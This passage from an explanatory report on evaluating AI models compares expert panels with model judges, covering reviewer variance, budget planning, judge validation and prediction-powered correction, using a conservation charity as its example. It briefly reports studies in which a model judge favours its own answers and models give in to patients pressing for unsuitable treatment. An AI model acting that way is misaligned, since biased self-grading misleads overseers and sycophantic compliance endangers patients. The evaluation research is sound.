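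Both sets of simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tracked who gave each rating. One dataset contained safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all by the same 123 people. The researchers simulated two models and replaced 30% of one model's responses with random ones, so they knew which was worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who had rated what and 0.045 when they kept each reviewer's ratings together. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equal, so ignoring the reviewers made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 20% random responses, the difference in accuracy was never significant when they kept each reviewer's ratings together,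 even with 50,000 ratings.

Splitting items between separate groups of reviewers can increase the number of ratings needed. In a dataset of toxic comments, a different group had rated each batch of 20. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for this, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of their eight measures and at least doubled on the others. The charity would take a similar risk if one group of conservators rated the questions about stone and an entirely separate group rated the questions about damp.

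Much of this evidence comes from crowd ratings of safety and toxicity, not from practitioners. The crowd workers chose between a few simple labels, the simulations compared models with those labels, and nobody rated professional advice. Riley and colleagues used professional translators, whose standards may vary less than conservators' do. None of the studies shows that the charity needs 25 reviewers or 1,000 ratings, but they support tracking each reviewer across questions and choosing between more questions and more reviewers depending on the claim being tested.

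### Describing the spread of opinion

Estimating how many conservators would accept the advice to recarve the figure requires asking more conservators, not adding more questions. If three of the six accept it, the 95% interval for the share of the profession that would do so runs from about 12% to 88%. Even if all six accept it, the interval extends down to 54%. With 100 conservators and an even split, it would run from about 40% to 60%. These calculations assume a random sample of the profession, which the charity's panel isn't.

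A rougher description needs fewer people. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on a dataset with 100 people's judgements of how pairs of sentences relate. About ten judgements per pair brought the models close to their best match with the spread of labels. The models needed roughly 20 to 50 to learn which pairs divided people most. This is only a loose guide to how many conservators the charity would need, because the result concerns training models and the task was labelling sentences.

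The charity could keep six conservators for the main comparison and send three or four contested questions to a random sample of 100 members of a professional register. It would have to report how many replied, because conservators with strong views on recarving may be more likely to answer.

### Planning from a pilot

The charity doesn't know its three variances, so it has to estimate them, and generalizability theory provides a method. As Kishore explains, a first study estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, and a calculation then predicts how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of reviewers or questions. The variance formula for two models is a simple case of this calculation.

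The same approach works for scoring people. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) projected that students' writing scores would have a reliability of 0.81 if two people marked two tasks from each student, and a higher reliability with more tasks.

To plan a comparison of two models under a fixed budget, the charity could proceed as follows:

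1. Decide what claim to make and what difference would matter. Suppose a lead of half a point would change which model the charity recommends. As a rough rule for a panel of about six, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three standard errors, so the target is about 0.167. Hillis and Schartz advise basing this choice mainly on practical importance and not simply adopting the difference seen in the pilot.
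2. Freeze the rubric and have six conservators from both schools rate both models' answers to 15 pilot questions. The questions should cover the same range as the main set.
3. Calculate each conservator's average difference between the models, and the average difference for each question. From every individual difference, subtract that conservator's average and that question's average, then add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by 5 × 14, or 70. This is the residual variance.
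4. Find the reviewer variance by taking the variance of the six conservators' averages and subtracting the residual variance divided by 15. Find the question variance by taking the variance of the 15 question averages and subtracting the residual variance divided by 6. If either result is negative, treat it as zero for now.
5. List the designs the charity can afford and calculate the standard error of each.

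Suppose the residual variance is 0.90, the conservators' averages have a variance of 0.16, and the question averages have a variance of 0.45. The reviewer variance is then 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, and the question variance is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, as in the earlier example.

The charity can pay for 66 hours of reviewers' time in the main study. Each reviewer needs three hours for briefing and calibration, plus 12 minutes for each pair of answers.

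| Design | Hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 reviewers, all rating 67 questions | 65.6 | 0.181 |
| 6 reviewers, all rating 40 questions | 66 | 0.167 |
| 8 reviewers, all rating 26 questions | 65.6 | 0.168 |
| 11 reviewers, all rating 15 questions | 66 | 0.186 |
| 10 reviewers, each rating 16 of 40 questions | 62 | 0.152 |

Among the crossed designs, six and eight reviewers do almost equally well, so the charity can choose between them for other reasons, such as covering more specialties. The overlapping design does best and costs slightly less. Four people rate each question, so the organiser can assign two from each school. But each answer's score is less reliable than with six reviewers, and the only mortar specialist may not see every answer about mortar unless the organiser arranges it.

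The calculation depends on estimates from the pilot, and the reviewer variance is the hardest to estimate. In Kishore's simulated example, the variance between three language models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The charity's estimate of 0.10 comes from six people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9. The charity should therefore repeat the calculation with a higher variance. At 0.20, the standard error would be 0.211 for six reviewers and 0.182 for ten in the overlapping design, and neither would meet the target.

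The charity could then find more money, accept that it will detect only larger differences, limit its claim to the conservators on the panel, or supplement the panel with a model judge. It can also check its assumptions during the main study. The clinicians' reliability in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. Whoever decides whether to add reviewers should see only the variances, not which model is ahead, because the charity might otherwise stop as soon as the model it prefers takes the lead.

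### With only three reviewers

Many panels have three reviewers because that is all the organiser could find. With the assumed variances and 40 questions, three conservators give a standard error of 0.220. Three people are too few to estimate precisely how much reviewers vary, so the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points on each side of the average difference. If the claim is only about those three conservators, the interval extends about 0.25 points on each side.

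If Model A leads by 0.4 points, the charity can report that the three conservators on this panel rated Model A's advice higher on average, but not that conservators in general prefer Model A. It should also report each conservator's average, because one reviewer who strongly prefers Model A can outweigh two who slightly prefer Model B.

Three reviewers can also establish that something exists. If one of them finds a false date and somebody confirms the error against a source, the size of the panel doesn't matter. Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof of disagreement between experts. Three psychiatrists are enough to show such disagreement, but not to estimate how common each outlook is among psychiatrists.

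Agreement among three reviewers is weak evidence of what the rest of their profession thinks. Even if the charity had picked its three conservators at random and all three accepted an answer, the share of the profession that would accept it could be as low as 29%.

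## Panels compared with automated benchmarks and model judges

The charity's main study will take 66 hours of reviewers' time, and the results will apply only to the versions of Models A and B that it tests. When a developer releases a new version, the conservators will have to repeat the study. An automated method could score the new version the same day, so the charity needs to know what it would lose by using one.

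### Three alternatives

The charity could build a fixed-answer test like SimpleQA. It would write 500 questions and answers about listed-building law and the properties of materials, then use software to count how many of a model's answers match.

In the second method, practitioners write a rubric and a model applies it, as in the NOHARM study of medical advice.

The third method uses a model judge without practitioners. The judge receives the question, the answer and perhaps some general criteria, and produces a score.

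| | Panel | Fixed answers | Practitioners' rubric applied by a model | Model judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for every new model | Low once the questions exist | High at first, then low | Low |
| Speed | Weeks | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours |
| Repeatability | Other reviewers may score differently | Exact | High while the same judge is available | High while the same judge is available |
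| Coverage | Few answers, but any quality a practitioner notices | Many questions, all with one short answer | Many answers, but only the listed qualities | Many answers, but only qualities the model recognises |
| Exposure to training data | Low if the questions are new | High once the test is public | High once the rubric is public | Low if the questions are new |
| Contested questions | Can show the split and the reasons | Unsuitable | Suitable only if the rubric covers each school | Tends to hide the split |

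### Cost, speed and repeatability

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare models' finished work with a human professional's, with both unlabelled. The work included spreadsheets and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, the researchers collected three samples of each model's work on 220 tasks and had three experts grade each sample. Each model therefore required 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time.

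Shorter answers cost less to rate, but the total still grows quickly. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports paying Rwandan clinicians about US$9.17 for each answer they rated. At that rate, rating 5,000 answers once each would cost about $46,000.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), estimates that a grader based on GPT-4.1 took less than a thousandth of the time and money that human graders did. The human graders were administrative and research assistants, not experts. Experts would presumably cost even more, but the charity can't learn from this study whether the model grades as well as they do.

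A model judge is also more repeatable than a panel. Dev and colleagues minimized the random variation in their models' output and found so little left that they ran each method only once. But a repeatable judge can make the same mistake every time, and once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the evaluation with it.

### Exposure to training data

A model may do well on a published test because the questions or answers were in its training data. The charity's panel can avoid this by rating answers to new questions each time, although this makes the scores harder to compare from year to year.

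Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tried to reduce the risk that models had already seen the test material by using business-school cases that publishers distribute only under licence. Their benchmark has 615 questions from 238 cases. They searched five public collections of training text and found no copies of the cases, but leading developers keep their own training data private, so the search can't rule out that the cases were used in training.

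Models can also score higher on a question when its subject appeared in their training data, even if the question itself did not. On finance questions, three leading models averaged 85.9% when the case described a real company and 70.9% when it described a fictional one. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on public filings and financial press coverage about the real companies. Most other disciplines showed no advantage for real companies. The charity should still be careful with questions about famous cathedrals, because a model could be repeating a published repair report instead of working out what to do.

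### A practitioner's rubric in a model's hands

Dev and colleagues tested five ways of having a model apply a rubric. They used four sets of expert-scored material: school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric into one prompt, generally did best. With this method, GPT-4.1's scores for the responses to harmful requests differed from the experts' by an average of 9.8% of the scale. The difference was 23.5% when a model split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.

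When GPT-4.1 was given the whole rubric in one prompt, its average error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts'. On the biology answers, its error was 1.5 points lower, but that difference could have been due to chance. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, and elaborate prompts may affect them differently.

Patel and colleagues started with the solutions that case authors write for instructors. A model turned each solution into a checklist, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each item as met or not. To test the result, three people with experience of grading business cases followed a procedure called staged unblinding:

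1. They checked that the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. They wrote their own checklist before seeing the model's answer.
3. They graded the answer with their own checklist.
4. They saw the automated checklist and rated it.
5. They saw the judge's score and rated that.
6. They compared the two checklists.
7. They compared the two scores.

The order matters because someone who has seen a plausible score may be reluctant to give a very different one. The charity could use the same procedure to test a model judge.

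The graders called the model judge's score acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time. The scores they gave before seeing it are better evidence, since approving a plausible score is easier than reaching it independently. The rank correlation between those scores and the judge's was 0.54, and the judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. The judge's score was within ten points of a grader's 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of graders.

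Those percentages are similar, but they come from only ten answers. With three graders, there are 30 comparisons of each kind, so the figures amount to 12 and 14 out of 30. Chance could easily have produced this small difference or masked a larger one.

As with NOHARM's scoring key, the judge ignores anything that isn't on the list. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this includes false or unsupported statements.

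### Ranking models is easier than judging an answer

Model judges can agree almost perfectly about which models are better while agreeing less about individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges score 32 models' responses to 100 writing tasks at 11 settings of the models' randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The average correlation between judges was 0.99 for their rankings of the 32 models and 0.72 for their scores of individual responses. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement on individual responses was 0.67.

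Averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the noise in individual scores, so some improvement is inevitable. The 32 models also varied widely in quality. Their average scores ran from 1.22 to 7.77 out of 10, and the worst were raw models not trained to follow instructions. Judges that can tell such different models apart may still be unable to separate two good ones. For DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average score, the judges' intraclass correlation was only 0.38, partly because some judges scored its responses much higher than others did.

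Patel and colleagues found the same contrast when they used three small models as judges. All three judges ranked the three tested models in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 35% of individual questions.

These figures compare judges with other judges, and comparisons with specialists give different results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and model judges compared the same answers from several AI tools. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but ranked the others differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness.

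The charity is comparing only two models. If Model B and the judge come from the same developer, a ranking in favour of Model B might reflect only that shared origin. The charity should at least use a judge from a third company.

### Errors that judges share

Song and colleagues argue that model judges often agree because they respond to the same surface cues, such as tidy formatting and a confident tone. The judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to one response, an investor pitch for a for-profit after-school tutoring company in China, and praised its format and projections, although China had banned that kind of business in 2021.

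The researchers then prompted the judges to list relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before scoring. Claude's score for the pitch fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. At least two of the judges apparently had the knowledge they needed but hadn't used it before.

The study contains no human ratings, so it can't show how often the judges were wrong. Song and colleagues also take the general fall in agreement after these instructions as a sign that the earlier agreement was shallow. But each judge was now writing its own rubric, and people with different rubrics would also agree less. When all the judges used the same five headings, such as content and style, the average correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.62. A shared rubric is supposed to increase agreement, so the rise doesn't prove that the agreement was empty.

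Comparisons with practitioners are better evidence of what judges miss. In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues compared model judges with experts in dietetics and mental health. *CQA-Eval* (2025) reports that agreement was much lower in these two fields than in an earlier study, where experts and GPT-4o agreed 75% of the time about the correctness of clinical answers. The judges Szymanski and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their study is useful mainly as an early warning that a judge's success in one field may not carry over to another.

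*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five model judges with six expert clinicians in evaluating advice for community health workers in Rwanda. The workers wrote simulated requests for help, and local clinicians and five language models answered them. According to the paper's journal version, the full dataset covers 5,422 requests in English and Kinyarwanda.

The best model judge matched the clinicians on only four of the eleven criteria. Some judges were consistently too harsh and others too lenient. The judges did worse in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that the local doctors had noticed. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, notes that combining the judges into a jury brought only limited improvement. It recommends testing a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that can assess completeness may still be poor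 at assessing safety.

Other studies suggest that model judges do best when the evidence is plain in the text. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), two clinicians and three model judges scored 72 cases. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.34 to 0.39 for whether an answer gave precise ages and milestones, and about 0.12 for whether it was complete. A rater has to know what an answer should include to notice that something is missing. The clinicians may also have disagreed with each other about completeness, which would lower the correlation however good the judges were.

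In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), model judges decided whether a model had given in to a patient who pressed for unsuitable treatment. The majority vote of three judges agreed almost perfectly with each of two physicians across 95 conversations (kappa of 0.957 and 0.936). But an organiser who looked only at this result would have missed that the physicians put 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations in a category called avoidance, which the judges' majority vote never used.

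More judges would help if their errors were independent. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four model judges on 50 answers to questions that lacked important facts. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether the answers showed enough uncertainty. The other clinician was also more lenient, so that alone is unremarkable, but combining the judges' verdicts did not make them more valid. A group of judges might likewise pass a confident answer about the charity's damp wall even though nobody knows how the wall is built.

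### "It agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other"

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 for GDPval, but they say it is not a full substitute for experts and still recommend expert comparison. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Researchers often argue that a judge can replace experts if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other, and the GDPval grader appears to come close to that standard.

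The 65.7% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Each comparison counted as 1 if the model's work was better than the human's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse, and agreement was 1 minus the gap between two such scores, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would have scored at least 50%. The figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for instance because they needed internet access or software it couldn't run.

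Even perfect parity wouldn't show that a judge is safe to use. Suppose a large group of conservators passes or fails 100 answers. They are unanimous on 50 and split 70% to 30% on each of the others. Two conservators picked at random will agree on all 50 unanimous answers and, on average, on 58% of the rest (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 79.

Suppose a judge always gives the majority verdict on the divided answers. It will agree with a randomly chosen conservator on 70% of them, or 35 answers, six more than a second conservator would. The judge can therefore get six of the unanimous answers wrong and still reach 79. Those six might include advice that every conservator recognised as dangerous. The judge's verdicts would also not show that 30% of the profession disagreed with it on half of the questions.

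A model judge that matches one expert can still fall short of a panel, because averaging the scores of six conservators who make different mistakes removes much of the error. Running one judge six times doesn't remove a bias that affects every run, such as models' tendency to favour their own responses. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts when it assessed the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to that tendency.

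### The examiner no model agreed with

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges reproduce both sides of a split among examiners. Three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, each using the question, the official marking rules and a reference answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three models studied most closely.

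Most of the difference came from three answers to a question about a company director's authority. The candidates reached the right conclusion but left out the section of the law that is decisive in the reference answer. The marking rules allow 0 to 1 points for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

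Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average mark of at least 5, and three gave an average between 4.5 and 5. The other model, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave an average of 2.33, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5, so no model consistently marked the way the strict examiner did. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three models.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the 22 models as following the majority. This slightly overstates the agreement, because four of them averaged less than 6, the lowest score that either examiner in the majority gave, so some models seem to have taken a middle position. The evidence comes from one strict examiner and one question, and a vote of two to one can't show which view is more common among Thai examiners. Still, an organiser who relied on any of these models alone would not have learned that a qualified examiner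 thought the answers deserved almost no marks.

Choosing a more capable model might not help. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and the three that scored highest still gave the disputed answers an average of about 6. The usual way of choosing a judge, which is to pick the model that agrees best with the panel's average, could make the problem worse. A model that marked like the strict examiner would be rejected, because the other two examiners dominate the average.

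### Averages and missing disagreements

When a model judge is tested against the average of experts' scores, it can do well by giving a score that no expert gave. The charity's recarving answer got scores of 5, 5, 4, 1, 1 and 2, so a judge that gave it a 3 would match the average exactly. Dev and colleagues treated combined expert scores as the truth. For the harmful requests, three people each decided whether a model had carried out the request, and the researchers added up the three decisions to get a score from 0 to 3. They interpreted the middle scores as partial compliance, but a 2 could also mean that two people saw full compliance and the third saw a refusal.

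Some researchers remove items on which raters disagreed before they test the judge. In *POET* (2026), a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, two clinicians rated 200 suggestions and gave the same score to 145. The judge matched 112 of those 145, or 77%. That figure excludes the other 55, on which a judge would be hardest to validate. Guerdan and colleagues showed that validating a judge on forced-choice ratings also has problems.

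Many validations also involve too few experts to test the parity argument properly. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to validate the judge and 21 used one to four. Measuring how well experts agree with each other requires at least two.

The argument works best where practitioners rarely disagree and the model judge has no persistent bias, as with checks on word limits or required fields. It is weakest for recarving the figure, where the charity most needs a panel.

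### Using a judge and a panel together

The charity can have a model judge score every answer and a panel rate a random subset, then use the panel's ratings to correct the judge's bias. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

Suppose owners have sent the charity 2,000 questions and Model A has answered them all. A judge passes or fails every answer. Six conservators do the same for 100 answers drawn at random, and the panel's score for an answer is the share of conservators who pass it. The formula is:

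> corrected average = judge's average on all answers − (judge's average on the subset − panel's average on the subset)

The judge's average score is 0.80 on all the answers and 0.82 on the subset, while the panel's average on the subset is 0.70. By the panel's standard, the judge's scores on the subset are 0.12 too high on average. The corrected average for all the answers is therefore 0.80 − 0.12, or 0.68.

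The charity could get the same figure by subtracting 0.02 from the panel's 0.70, because the judge's scores suggest that the subset was slightly better than the full set. The judge's scores are used only for this adjustment, so a poor judge can make the corrected average less precise but doesn't bias it.

With so many answers, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the subset. The standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the differences between the judge's and the panel's scores, divided by the square root of the number of answers in the subset. Suppose the judge's scores and the panel's scores both have a standard deviation of 0.40. Without a judge, the panel's 100 ratings give a standard error of 0.040. With one, the result depends on how closely the two sets of scores correlate:

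| Correlation between judge and panel | Standard error after correction | Standard error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 0.54 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| 0.30 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.90 is very useful, since the panel would have to rate about 500 answers to get the same precision without the judge. At 0.54, the rank correlation in Patel and colleagues' small test, the judge barely helps. At 0.30, the charity would do better to ignore it. The last column shows a refinement that avoids this problem by multiplying the judge's adjustment of −0.02 by a weight between 0 and 1. The charity can estimate the weight from the subset, and a poor judge gets a low weight.

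The subset that the conservators rate has to be a random sample of the answers. If they rated only the answers they found interesting, or if the charity dropped the ones the conservators disagreed about, the correction would apply only to answers like those that were kept. The judge's version and prompt must also stay the same throughout.

Each model needs its own correction. Suppose the judge gives Model B an average of 0.78 overall. On the subset that the panel also scored, the judge gives it 0.80 and the panel gives it 0.76. Subtracting that difference of 0.04 from the overall average gives Model B a corrected average of 0.74. The judge alone would have put Model A ahead by 0.02, but after correction Model B leads by 0.06. A single correction for both models would have missed that the judge scores Model A further above the panel than it scores Model B. The charity would still need to test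 whether chance could explain a lead of 0.06.

The method corrects averages but leaves individual scores unchanged, so the charity can't use the corrected average to decide which answers are safe to send to owners. If the judge passes an answer that recommends sandblasting soft limestone, that answer still passes after the correction.

### When the panel itself is split

The correction treats the panel's average as the truth. It removes the difference between the judge and these six conservators, so using it assumes that their average is worth estimating and that the panel has the right mix of views.

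Suppose the panel's 0.70 combines an average of 0.85 from the restorers and 0.55 from the conservative repairers. The charity can apply the formula to each school:

- restorers: 0.80 − (0.82 − 0.85) = 0.83
- conservative repairers: 0.80 − (0.82 − 0.55) = 0.53

The combined estimate of 0.68 describes neither school, so the charity should publish the two estimates separately.

The judge may also be more useful for one school than the other. If its scores correlate at 0.90 with the restorers' and at 0.30 with the conservative repairers', it will make the estimate for the restorers much more precise but barely improve the one for the repairers. Each estimate still depends on only three people, so having the judge score 20,000 answers instead of 2,000 would not show what other conservators think.

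A random subset can also include very few of the contested questions. If 40 of the 2,000 questions are about recarving worn stone, a sample of 100 will contain about two of them. The conservators should rate the answers to all 40, and the charity can use the judge, with the correction, for the other 1,960.
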